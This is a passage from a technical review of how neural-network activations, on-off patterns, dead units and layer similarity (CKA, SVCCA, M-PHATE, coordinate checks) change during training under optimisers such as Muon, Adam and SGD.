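Their theory gives a reason to expect the effect to vary. Suppose a weight matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 1, and Muon's step has the same singular directions. If the step adds 0.5 to each value, the stable rank rises from 1.22 to 1.37. If it subtracts 0.5 from each, the stable rank falls to 1.08. Equal-sized changes can therefore flatten a spectrum or concentrate it. Beneventano and colleagues derived an exact condition for flattening in a simplified regression problem, which depends on how the data constrain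 the weights.

The paper again reports flatter weight spectra under Muon in a larger language model with 124 million parameters. In the matrix that feeds the attention layer, the effective rank by the paper's formula was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW. This comparison used one seed and the same learning rate for both optimisers, rather than a rate tuned for each.

The reversal does not hold for vision models in general. Muon performed best overall in Ruan and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, which used larger models and tuned each optimiser's learning rate. AdamW's behaviour in the small image model is more useful as a warning to anyone trying to identify an optimiser. It shows that a high stable rank in an image model's weights does not rule out AdamW, even though a low one may point to AdamW in a language model.

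## Which inputs switch units on, and when the pattern settles

Rescaling the units of a ReLU network can change the size and spectrum of its activations without changing its outputs. Such rescaling does not affect the activation pattern, which records only which units are on for a given input. The pattern also determines which linear function the network applies to that input.

### How a pattern selects a linear map

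In the small network from the start, the input $(1, 2)$ turns on units 1 and 3. Unit 2 contributes nothing, so the output weights combine the incoming weights of the other two units:

$$1\times(1,\,0.5) - 0.5\times(0,\,0.5) = (1,\,0.25).$$

The output is therefore $x_1 + 0.25x_2$, which gives 1.5 as before. The same formula holds for every input with this pattern. The input $(-1, 4)$ turns on all three units, and the formula becomes $0.25x_2$, so small changes in $x_1$ do not affect the output.

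Deeper networks work the same way. Let $D_\ell$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $\ell$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, show that the linear map around an input is a product of these matrices and the weight matrices. With two hidden layers, it is

$$K = W_2 D_2 W_1 D_1 W_0,$$

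where $W_0$ holds the first layer's weights and $W_2$ holds the output weights. Biases add a constant.

A training step can change the numbers in the $W$ matrices while every $D$ stays the same, which adjusts an existing linear map. It can also switch a unit on or off for some input, which changes the network's structure by opening or closing a path through it. This change need not be large, because the unit's activation is zero at the moment it switches, so the output doesn't jump even though its sensitivity to the input does.

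### Counting patterns on CIFAR-10

Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021), in *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, used image networks whose layers apply the same set of units, called filters, at every position in an image. A pattern records which of a layer's filters are on at one position. At each measurement, they froze the network, passed all the CIFAR-10 training images through it and counted how often each pattern occurred in each layer. A layer with 64 filters has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible patterns, so they stored only those that occurred, in a hash table on the graphics processor.

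They summarised the pattern counts by entropy. If a fraction $q_a$ of the observations has pattern $a$, the entropy is $-\sum_a q_a\log_2 q_a$. Dividing by the largest value possible for that layer and data set gives a score between 0 and 1. A layer with a single pattern scores 0 and acts as one linear map on all the data.

Architecture had a large effect on pattern entropy. Hartmann and colleagues compared 25 runs of ResNet-20, which has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, with 25 runs of the same network without them. Entropy fell within the first 40 training steps in both designs, but without skip connections it fell further and then recovered slowly. An early dip in entropy is therefore not a sign that a run is failing.

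The learning-rate schedule affected when the patterns reached their final state. To measure this, Hartmann and colleagues compared the pattern counts $c_a$ at each moment with the counts $c'_a$ at the end of training:

$$J = \frac{\sum_a \min(c_a, c'_a)}{\sum_a \max(c_a, c'_a)}.$$

In the network without skip connections, the similarity $J$ reached about 50 per cent in the first block of layers after a few epochs. By epoch 100 of 200, it had reached only about 17 per cent in the second block and 6 to 7 per cent in the last layer. The learning rate then fell by a factor of ten, and within a few steps $J$ rose to about 97 per cent in the first block, 60 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the last. When the learning rate instead rose and fell in cycles, $J$ did too, and was higher whenever the rate was lower.

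A sudden jump in this trajectory could therefore reveal a drop in the learning rate in a run whose settings are lost, if the final network is still available. The low values before the jump are harder to interpret, because switching a single filter changes the pattern. If each of 64 filters independently had a 2 per cent chance of differing from its final state, only about 27 per cent of the patterns would match exactly. $J$ could therefore be low even when most individual units are close to their final behaviour.

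### The Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator

The Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator, or OUI, measures how evenly each unit divides a batch of inputs. The version that Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *OUI as a Structural Observable*, describe takes a batch of $B$ inputs and counts the number $s_j$ that turn on unit $j$. It then takes the smaller of the two groups, on or off, divides its size by half the batch and averages over the $d$ units in the layer:

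$$\text{OUI} = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d \frac{\min(s_j,\; B-s_j)}{\lfloor B/2\rfloor}.$$

Suppose a layer has three units and the batch has eight inputs. The units are on for 4, 2 and 8 inputs, so the smaller groups contain 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by 4 gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the layer scores 0.5. A unit that is always on or always off scores 0 because it doesn't distinguish between the inputs.

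OUI needs no labels and little computation, but it doesn't measure how units relate to one another. If every unit in a layer were on for the same half of the batch, the layer would score 1 even though it had only two patterns. Measuring the entropy of the patterns would reveal the duplication.

The first tests varied weight decay. The researchers trained DenseNet-BC-100, an image network, on CIFAR-100 with seven values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. By about 15 per cent of training, the OUI trajectories had separated in a pattern that predicted which runs would do well on new images. Weak decay kept OUI near 0.9 and strong decay pushed it below 0.6, while the best runs settled around 0.7.

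Those values come from an earlier version of OUI, which compared pairs of inputs and measured the share of units whose states differed. The two versions use different scales, so a target range from one can't be used with the other. For example, if every unit in a wide layer is on for a random quarter of the inputs, the pairwise version gives about 0.75 and the batch version gives 0.5.

### Actors, critics and learning rates

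Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026), in *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, tested the batch version in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards rather than correct answers. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate future reward. They tested three simple control tasks at 13 learning rates with ten random seeds, giving 390 runs. They used Adam throughout and measured OUI on a fixed probe set for each task.

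The best runs combined a high OUI in the actor with an intermediate one in the critic, so no single value of OUI is good for every network, even within one training run. At low learning rates, the critic's OUI was high but hardly changed, and learning was slow. At high rates, many of the critic's units became always on or always off, usually before performance collapsed, and the actor's OUI eventually fell too. These differences were already clear after 10 per cent of training.

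The researchers also tested whether OUI could pick out promising runs at that early point. They counted a run as successful if its final reward was in the top fifth for its task. A rule that combined early reward with OUI kept 11 runs, of which 82 per cent succeeded. A rule based on early reward alone kept 26, of which 42 per cent succeeded. But the combined rule found only about a ninth of the successful runs. None of the competing rules used the learning rate, which the experimenter already knows, so the test doesn't show how much OUI adds to it.

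OUI also differs from a count of how many units switch, because OUI changes only when more states flip one way than the other. Suppose a unit is on for four of eight inputs, and a training step turns it on for two of the other inputs and off for two of the original four. Its state has flipped for half of the inputs, but it still scores 1.

A low OUI in an unknown run is ambiguous, because strong weight decay lowered it in the image network and a high learning rate lowered it in PPO. The evidence also comes largely from one group of Spanish researchers. *Applicability of memorization indicators for early spotting of overfitting* (Lehmler et al., 2026), from a separate group, records the share of inputs that turns on each ReLU unit in networks that decode electrical signals from muscles. This share underlies OUI, but the paper does not test OUI itself.

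In *OUIDecay* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), the same Spanish group also used OUI to control training. A program measured OUI every 500 steps and gave layers with higher values more weight decay. This produced the lowest average validation loss in seven of eight settings, with three seeds each. The result supports OUI as a practical control signal, but an OUI trajectory recorded during such a run partly reflects the program's own adjustments.

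OUI suits ReLU and similar functions, which output little or nothing when the pre-activation is negative. With GELU, an "off" unit still passes on small values, so the pattern selects a linear map only approximately. With the hyperbolic tangent, a strongly negative pre-activation gives an output near −1, so it makes little sense to call the unit off.

### What individual units learn to separate

A unit can be on for half the inputs throughout training while the inputs in that half change completely. OUI would miss this change, but a record of each unit's response to each input would show it. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, made 2,350 recordings of data for each unit and input while a network learned to recognise handwritten digits. For each of 30,000 inputs, they recorded whether a higher activation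 in a given unit would raise or lower the loss. For most inputs, the direction of this effect never changed during training, and the two groups were roughly equal in size, so each unit received a consistent signal to separate the inputs into two halves.

ReLU units did not separate the halves completely, but they separated them much more accurately among the inputs that turned them on, since a ReLU unit gets no gradient from inputs that leave it off. In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) studied how this affects groups of similar inputs. They built noisy artificial data from 30 templates, divided the templates into two classes, and recorded each unit's pre-activations after every epoch.

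Within one class, pre-activations in a unit rose for the templates that already produced high values and fell for the others. Some fell even though raising them would have lowered the loss. Peiffer and colleagues attribute this to difficult examples, which resemble the other class and came to dominate the loss around the sixth epoch. The effect disappeared when they removed the ReLU, used a single hidden unit or reduced the noise. Different units specialised in different templates, and small differences in their random initial weights determined which. The experiment used a single hidden layer and artificial data, so it shows one way patterns could form, but not whether they form this way in large networks.

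### Whether patterns settle before weights

Pérez-Corral and colleagues propose that training has two phases, in which the network first establishes its activation patterns and then mostly adjusts weights within them. If this is right, recordings of the patterns could show when a network's structure had formed, even while its loss was still falling.

They tested the idea on 18 combinations of model and data set, from small networks to transformers with ReLU in the feed-forward layers. After every batch, they measured the average absolute change in the weights and the fraction of on-off states that had flipped on a fixed set of validation inputs. They smoothed both curves and rescaled each to run from about 0 to 1, then used its average height to measure how late the change continued. Dividing the average for weights by the average for patterns gives a ratio above 1 when pattern changes die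 down earlier than weight changes.

The ratio averaged 3.85 and ranged from 0.71 to 12. It was highest for GPT-2 on text, where the weight curve averaged 0.97 and the pattern curve 0.08. In five of the 18 cases it was 1.23 or lower, and in one of these the patterns settled later than the weights.

The optimiser could produce part of this result. Adam's step size depends little on the overall size of the gradient, so with a constant learning rate the weights can keep moving at nearly the same speed however well the network has learned. Pérez-Corral and colleagues used no learning-rate schedule, and their average ratio is 1.8 for the six runs with SGD and 4.9 for the twelve with Adam or AdamW. All the transformers used AdamW, so architecture may explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that the ratio partly measures how long the optimiser keeps taking large steps.

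Rescaling each curve separately can also exaggerate the difference. If many units flip in the first few hundred steps, that burst sets the top of the scale and makes later flips look negligible, even though a low rate of change can add up. If 0.1 per cent of states flipped at random in each step, about 63 per cent would have flipped at least once after 1,000 steps.

Larger weights offer another explanation. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues proved in the PPO paper that, for a small step, the probability that a unit flips for a given input is approximately

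$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \eta\, f(0)\, \mathbb{E}|u|,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $f(0)$ is the density of the pre-activation at zero, and $u$ is the speed at which the update moves it. If a unit's incoming weights double, its pre-activations spread out and $f(0)$ halves. The same step then causes half as many flips. The flip rate can therefore fall simply because weights grow.

The paper proves that, for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough change in the weights leaves the pattern intact. This is equally true at the start and end of training, so the theorem doesn't imply that patterns settle first or help us choose between the explanations above.

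On CIFAR-10, Hartmann and colleagues found that patterns in deep layers moved close to their final state only after the learning rate fell, which is evidence against early settling in those layers. Their measure is stricter, since it requires whole patterns to match, but it compares each state with the end of training rather than with the previous step. Together, the two studies support the narrower claim that flips become rarer early in many networks, while patterns in deep layers can keep drifting as long as the learning rate stays high. A fairer test would measure how far both weights and patterns are from their final values, under each optimiser and with a decaying learning rate.

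### Dead and dormant units

A ReLU unit that is off for every input gets no gradient, so its incoming weights stop learning. It can recover only if something else, such as a change in an earlier layer, changes its pre-activations. Researchers call such a unit "dead" and one that is on for almost no inputs "dormant". *SingularClip* (2026) notes that the proportion of dormant units tends to grow when the training data or task keeps changing, which reduces the network's capacity to learn. Remedies include resetting these units and normalising their pre-activations.

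Counts of dead units from different papers are often not comparable, because "dead" has several definitions. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) counts a unit as dead only if both its incoming and outgoing weights have collapsed. A unit that is off on a small probe set might not meet this condition, since other inputs may turn it on. Counting single units can also miss unused capacity. Shirodkar found that a standard optimiser can leave a dead direction spread across several units, none of which looks dead on its own.

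The clearest recent evidence that the optimiser affects the number of dead units concerns Muon. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, traced the problem to the shape of the weight matrix. The feed-forward layers of a transformer usually have more hidden units than inputs, so their weight matrices have more rows than columns. Muon makes the singular values of the update equal, but in such a matrix the rows can still have very different lengths. Take a momentum matrix for three units with two inputs:

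$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0.01&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Muon's step is almost identical to $M$, so the third unit's weights move a hundred times less than the others'. Adam's first step would move all the weights with nonzero gradients by the same amount. Under Muon, a unit with a small gradient learns slowly, contributes little to the output and keeps getting small gradients. This can't happen in a square matrix, because equal singular values give all the rows the same length.

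In a model with 340 million parameters, Muon left a distinct group of units with almost no updates. Rescaling the rows of each update to equal length removed this group and lowered the validation loss. The rest of the training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the form of the update caused the problem.

Dewulf and colleagues then examined two public models trained with Muon. Their feed-forward layers use relatives of SwiGLU, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. The researchers therefore counted a unit as dead if its share of the update was below 1 per cent of the layer's average and its typical activation was below 5 per cent of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 1 per cent of the units were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28 per cent of the units in the first layer were dead. Almost all of these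 units were dead on every data set tested, including web text, mathematics and code, so they were not simply specialised for a kind of input that was missing.

These findings are compatible with the broad activation spectra that Jha and Reagen found under Muon, because the remaining units can still vary along many directions. They don't show that Muon produces more dead units than AdamW, since neither public model has a counterpart trained with AdamW. Where the dead units are may be more informative than how many there are. Laguna-XS.2's later layers consist of many small sub-networks with wide matrices (fewer hidden units than inputs), and the researchers found no such group of dead units there. Dead units in layers with tall matrices but not wide ones would fit Muon's update rule, although nobody has tested this as a way to identify the optimiser.

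## Comparing a layer or unit with itself at different times

A layer's mean, kurtosis and spectrum can all stay the same while its units change what they respond to. The table shows the activations of two units on the same four inputs at three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| B | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| C | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

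The mean is 1 at every checkpoint, and the kurtosis, spectrum, OUI and counts of on-off patterns don't change either. But between A and B the two units swap roles, and between A and C unit 2 starts to divide the inputs differently. To notice either change, a researcher has to keep the activations for every input and compare whole tables from different checkpoints. Comparing with the first checkpoint shows how much a layer has changed, and comparing with the last shows how close it is to its final state.

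### Centred kernel alignment

The usual measure for whole layers is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be a layer's tables at two checkpoints, with each unit's mean subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

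The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit in one table and every unit in the other. It also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which compare every pair of inputs. CKA therefore measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the layer represents the same inputs as similar at both checkpoints.

In the example, subtracting the mean turns every activation into 1 or −1, and the denominator is always 32. The numerator is 32 for A and B, so their CKA is 1. For A and C it is 16, so their CKA is 0.5. CKA detects the new division of the inputs but not the swap.

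CKA ignores swaps between units by design, because networks with different random starts need not put the same feature in the same unit. It also ignores rotations and changes in a layer's overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs and whose tables have full rank.

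Rescaling a single unit affects CKA, even when the unit's outgoing weights compensate. If unit 2's activations at checkpoint A are multiplied by ten, the CKA between the original and rescaled tables is 0.71.

Directions with a large variance can also hide changes in the others. Suppose a layer has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of ten others. If the large direction stays the same but unrelated directions replace all ten small ones, CKA is still 0.999. A CKA near 1 is therefore weak evidence that learning has stopped in a layer whose variance is concentrated in a few directions. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both tables of activations.

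### The order in which layers settle

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It first keeps enough directions to cover 99 per cent of each table's variance. It then pairs directions from the two tables so that their values correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Unlike CKA, it weights every pair equally, however much variance the pair accounts for.

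Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state in two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Layers near the input broadly settled first, although the layers closest to the output did not fit this order. They then stopped updating the layers one by one during training, starting with the layer nearest the input, which saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

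This order arises partly because a layer's activations depend on all the weights below it, so a deep layer can hardly settle while the layers beneath it are still changing. The finding also fits the on-off patterns that Hartmann and colleagues recorded, which took longest to get close to their final state in the deepest layers. But later work shows that the order is not universal.

### Architecture and optimiser over 4,000 epochs

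Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared each layer with itself at nearly every pair of moments in training. They mainly used ResNet-18, an image network with skip connections, and the image transformer ViT-B/16. Most runs lasted 4,000 epochs, continuing long after the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. The learning rate stayed constant, so no drop in the rate could cause a sudden change. For CIFAR-10, they computed CKA on 2,048 test images.

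The result for each layer is a square map with training time on both axes. If a layer changes little for a while, then changes quickly and settles again, the map shows separate blocks of high similarity. Sharon and Dar relate these blocks to three phases, in which the network first learns general features, then memorises unusual or mislabelled examples, and finally keeps changing after it has fitted the training data.

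The blocks were clearer in the transformer than in ResNet-18. The transformer's layers also changed at the same times, whereas ResNet-18's layers changed at different times. Sharon and Dar attribute the transformer's synchrony to the strong effect of its skip connections. When all layers change together, the cause may therefore be the architecture rather than the optimiser.

The blocks were also clearer and the transitions more abrupt with SGD than with Adam, but the main Adam runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the SGD runs without momentum used higher rates. Without results across a range of rates for each optimiser, the difference could partly reflect how fast the networks changed.

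The blocks and phases are also not fully independent, because Sharon and Dar placed the boundary between the first two phases by hand, using the CKA maps as a guide. The boundary of the third phase is more objective, because they set it where training error fell below 0.001.

They found that, under Adam, the first layer of ResNet-18 initially moved away from its random initial state. Once the network had fitted the training data, the layer became more similar to that state than to its state at the epochs with the lowest test error. It also became similar to other random initial states, so a researcher could look for this return without the original initial weights.

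The return did not appear with SGD or in the transformer. It also disappeared under Adam when the researchers raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01, which largely turns off Adam's separate scaling of each weight. They conclude that this scaling is necessary for the return. But a larger $\epsilon$ also makes the steps smaller, so the test does not fully isolate the scaling. The scaling is also not sufficient, since narrower versions of ResNet-18 did not show the return under Adam.

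As a second measure, Sharon and Dar trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations at each epoch and checked how often classifiers from different epochs agreed. By this measure, the first layer also returned towards its random state, but only temporarily. A return of this kind would suggest Adam in a wide convolutional network (one that applies the same units across an image), but its absence would be little evidence either way.

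### Following single units with M-PHATE

CKA does not detect when units swap roles, so following a unit's role requires comparing that unit with itself at earlier points in training. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced M-PHATE, which does this for all units at once and plots the result in two or three dimensions, with each point representing one unit at one moment in training.

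The method first standardises each unit's activations at each recording, by subtracting their mean over the $p$ probe inputs and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of rescaling a unit. It is also undefined for a dead unit, whose standard deviation is zero. If two standardised lists of activations have a correlation of $r$, the distance $D$ between them satisfies

$$D^2 = 2p(1-r).$$

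M-PHATE then builds a graph with two kinds of link. Within a recording, it links units $i$ and $j$ with strength $\exp(-(D/b_i)^\alpha)$, where $b_i$ is the distance from unit $i$ to one of its nearest neighbours and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the links weaken with distance. Across recordings, it links each unit to itself with strength $\exp(-D^2/b^2)$, using one scale $b$ for all units. It does not directly link different units at different times.

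In the opening example, each unit has a correlation of 0 with itself between A and B, so both links across time are weak. Between A and C, only unit 2's link is weak. The graph therefore shows the swap, which CKA does not detect.

The last step uses PHATE, an existing method for visualising complex data. For each point, PHATE calculates where a random walk on the graph is likely to be after several steps, if the walk is more likely to follow strong links. It then places points with similar destinations close together in the picture.

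The first test used a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The points moved in large jumps early in training and smaller ones later. Units that responded most strongly to the same digit gradually came together, even when they were in different layers.

### Forgetting and memorising

Gigante and colleagues next trained networks on five tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to tell two digits apart. They compared Adam with Adagrad, an older, related optimiser that divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. A third method, rehearsal, used Adam but also replayed some examples from earlier tasks.

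They tested three versions of the problem, in which the network had separate outputs for each task, used the same pair of outputs for every task, or had to choose among all ten digits without being given the current task. In the pictures, networks trained with Adam tended to reorganise abruptly when the task changed. To measure this, they grouped nearby units in the picture before and after each change and computed how well the groupings agreed (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). The table gives the final validation loss followed by this agreement score, averaged over 20 random seeds.

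| Version | Adagrad | Adam | Adam with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 0.104; 0.772 | 0.042; 0.716 | 0.047; 0.741 |
| Shared outputs | 0.462; 0.768 | 1.062; 0.740 | 0.709; 0.719 |
| All ten digits | 1.884; 0.632 | 4.156; 0.466 | 2.904; 0.614 |

Gigante and colleagues report a correlation of −0.94 between agreement and loss. Most of it comes from the ten-digit version, which has the highest losses and the lowest agreement. Across the six results for the other two versions, the correlation is about −0.1. With separate outputs, Adagrad preserved the groups best but had the highest loss.

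The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. Adam's learning rate was $10^{-5}$ and Adagrad's was $10^{-4}$, and Adagrad's steps shrink as its sum of squared gradients grows, so Adagrad could preserve the groups just because it changes the network less during later tasks. Rehearsal used the same optimiser as plain Adam but gave higher agreement in two of the three versions, so the order of the training data affects the pictures too.

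In the third experiment, on memorisation, the researchers trained eight versions of a network with three layers of 128 units. Some used methods that discourage overfitting, such as dropout, and two had to memorise random labels or images made of random pixels. The researchers measured how widely the points spread out at each moment and added up the results. The total was 382 with dropout, 0.42 with random labels and 0.03 with random pixels. Networks with a wider spread tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss (rank correlation −0.98).

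Gigante and colleagues suggest that memorising makes units respond to few images and therefore behave alike, while dropout exposes units to different gradients and makes them diverge. The pattern also appeared when they made the plots from training data alone, so it could help when no validation data are available. But the two most extreme cases of memorisation also changed the task, so a small spread in an unfamiliar run could come from unusual data as well as from memorisation.

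### Recurrent networks and systems with known dynamics

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, so each unit has a separate activation at every step. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these networks and calls the result MM-PHATE. Each point represents one unit at one step of the sequence and one epoch of training. The graph links different units within the same step and epoch, and links each unit to itself across steps and epochs.

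To check what the pictures recover, Xie and colleagues built artificial units from systems with known behaviour. One was the Hopf bifurcation, in which a system settles to rest when a parameter $\mu$ is negative and into an oscillation of radius $\sqrt\mu$ when it is positive. Six units followed a system in which $\mu$ rose from −1 to 2 over the simulated epochs, and four followed one in which it stayed at −1.

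MM-PHATE showed the oscillations after the change as a single loop, with the epochs in order. Standard methods mostly produced larger and larger loops, because the size of the oscillation dominated their plots. Standardising activations helps show that the kind of motion has stayed the same, but it hides growth in size, which a researcher may want to detect.

MM-PHATE also separated the Hopf system from a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one resting state splits into two. However, it can separate units even when their underlying dynamics are the same. In another test, two groups of units had the same underlying motion, but the coordinates of one group were smoothly distorted. MM-PHATE kept the overall loop but placed the two groups in separate clusters.

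They then trained a recurrent network with 20 units to infer the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its neurons. The picture showed a reorganisation between about epochs 40 and 90, roughly when validation accuracy rose and levelled off. Every trained network they describe in detail used Adam, so the results don't show how the pictures vary with the optimiser.

### From a picture to a measurement

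A picture in two or three dimensions has to distort a graph with thousands of points. In the MNIST experiment, M-PHATE preserved on average only 26 per cent of a unit's ten nearest neighbours within the same epoch, though the best alternative preserved only 19 per cent. Across time, it preserved 95 per cent of the ten nearest versions of the same unit at other epochs. A sudden jump in a unit's path is therefore better evidence than the unit's closeness to another unit, and paths may cross only because the picture has so few dimensions.

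Gigante and colleagues' measures of grouping and spread don't solve this problem, because they use positions in the plot. Correlating a unit's activations at two checkpoints would be a more direct check. To test whether a group of units matters to the network, one can remove the group and measure the loss.

The reach experiment shows why such checks matter. Late in training, the units' positions at early steps of the sequence spread further apart, but the picture alone could not show whether the network had learned more about the task. Xie and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden activations and estimated how much information the activations contained about the reach. Neither measure kept rising at the early steps, so the extra variety was mostly irrelevant to the task.

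### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Comparing a layer with its initial state also helps to distinguish the lazy training regime from the feature-learning regime, in which hidden activations change substantially. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes the lazy regime as one in which hidden activations stay practically unchanged during training.

A lazy network can still learn, because many tiny changes can add up. Consider an output that combines $n$ hidden units with weights $v_i$ of 1 or −1:

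$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i h_i .$$

If every activation $h_i$ moves by $v_i/\sqrt n$, the output moves by exactly 1. Each activation has to move by 0.1 with 100 units, but only by 0.01 with 10,000. The loss can therefore fall substantially while the recorded hidden activations barely change.

A simple test of how much a layer has changed is the relative change $\|X_t-X_0\|_F/\|X_0\|_F$, where $X_0$ and $X_t$ are the layer's tables at the start and at step $t$. CKA with the initial state is a poorer test because it ignores overall scale. If all activations double, the relative change is 1, but CKA stays at 1, the value it gives for identical tables. Testing only one layer can also mislead, since the first layer of an image network may stay close to its initial state while deeper layers learn.

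In theory, very wide networks with standard initial weights should be lazy if their learning rate is small enough to keep training stable, but wide networks do learn features in practice. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this is because real networks have finite width and take larger steps than the theory allows.

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, argue that the loss function is the main explanation. With squared error, stable training requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the network's width, and the changes in the hidden activations then vanish as the network widens. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the rate can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$. The raw outputs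 then grow without limit as width increases, but they affect training only through the probabilities computed from them, so the hidden activations still change during training without becoming unstable. Their experiments with SGD and Adam, on images and text, support this. A nearly constant activation record may therefore reflect the network's width and loss function rather than its optimiser.

### The coordinate check

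Changing a network's width can make some layers change too fast and others too slowly. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives a worked example with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, $f(x) = V^\top Ux$, where $x$ is a single number. Under standard settings, the $n$ entries of $U$ start with variance 1 and those of $V$ with variance $1/n$. After one step of SGD with a learning rate of 1, the output is

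$$f(x) = (V+\theta U)^\top (U+\theta V)\,x,$$

where $\theta$ depends on the data and the loss. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term $\theta\,U^\top U$. Since $U^\top U$ is about $n$, the output jumps by about $n\theta$ when $x=1$. Each hidden activation moves by only about $\theta/\sqrt n$, and the gap widens with $n$.

Dividing the learning rate by $n$ stabilises the output but makes the hidden changes even smaller. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, instead adjusts each layer's initial scale and learning rate separately as width changes. In this example, $V$ has initial variance $1/n^2$ and learning rate $1/n$, and $U$ has learning rate $n$. The table gives the approximate sizes of the changes after one step, for $x=1$ and small $\theta$.

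| Settings | Hidden, width 100 | Hidden, width 10,000 | Output, width 100 | Output, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rate 1 | $0.1\theta$ | $0.01\theta$ | $100\theta$ | $10{,}000\theta$ |
| Standard, rate $1/n$ | $0.001\theta$ | $0.000001\theta$ | $\theta$ | $\theta$ |
| μP | $\theta$ | $\theta$ | $2\theta$ | $2\theta$ |

The coordinate check applies the same comparison to real networks. A researcher builds one design at several widths, trains each version for a few steps and records how far the typical coordinate of each activation vector has moved from its initial value. A plot of these changes against width should be flat. If the line rises, the layer will become unstable in wider networks, and if it falls, the layer will hardly learn in them.

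*Tensor Programs V* demonstrates the check on a transformer over four steps of Adam. Under standard settings, changes in the outputs and attention scores grew with width, but changes in the word embeddings did not. A learning rate low enough to control the outputs of a very wide model would therefore leave its embeddings almost untrained. Under μP, all three changes stayed roughly constant across widths.

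Researchers still use the check when they design optimisers. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) applied it to a new variant of AdamW at five widths from 128 to 2,048, for 20 steps with five random seeds. The activation-size curves for the different widths nearly coincided, which supports using the same setting for the new part of the optimiser at every width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related quantity, the change in pre-activations after one step, to set learning rates in networks with parallel branches. It averages this change over the whole network rather than fixing it for one typical layer.

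The basic check can miss a layer whose own weights hardly learn, because its activations also change when earlier layers do. Haas and colleagues therefore split the change in a layer's pre-activations $h$ into two parts:

$$\Delta h = (\Delta W)\,x_t + W_0\,(\Delta x).$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's current input, $W_0$ is its initial weights, and $\Delta$ marks a change since the start of training. The first part comes from changes in the layer's own weights, and the second from changes in earlier layers. If the first part shrinks as width grows while the second stays level, the total can look normal even though the layer contributes less and less.

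Passing the check early in training also doesn't guarantee that networks of different widths will keep changing at the same rate. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) followed language models of different widths through training with AdamW and measured how much each update to a layer's weights changed the layer's output, relative to the output's size. This relative change is the product of the relative change in the weights and an alignment ratio, which compares how strongly the update and the existing weights act on the layer's inputs for their size.

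μP assumes that the alignment ratio grows with width, so it makes the relative weight changes smaller in wider networks. In the layer that Kosson and colleagues show, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at both widths. With the usual form of weight decay, the wider network's output then changed more slowly. The rates matched only when the researchers raised the weight decay setting as μP lowered the learning rate, which eventually cancelled μP's reduction in the relative weight changes.

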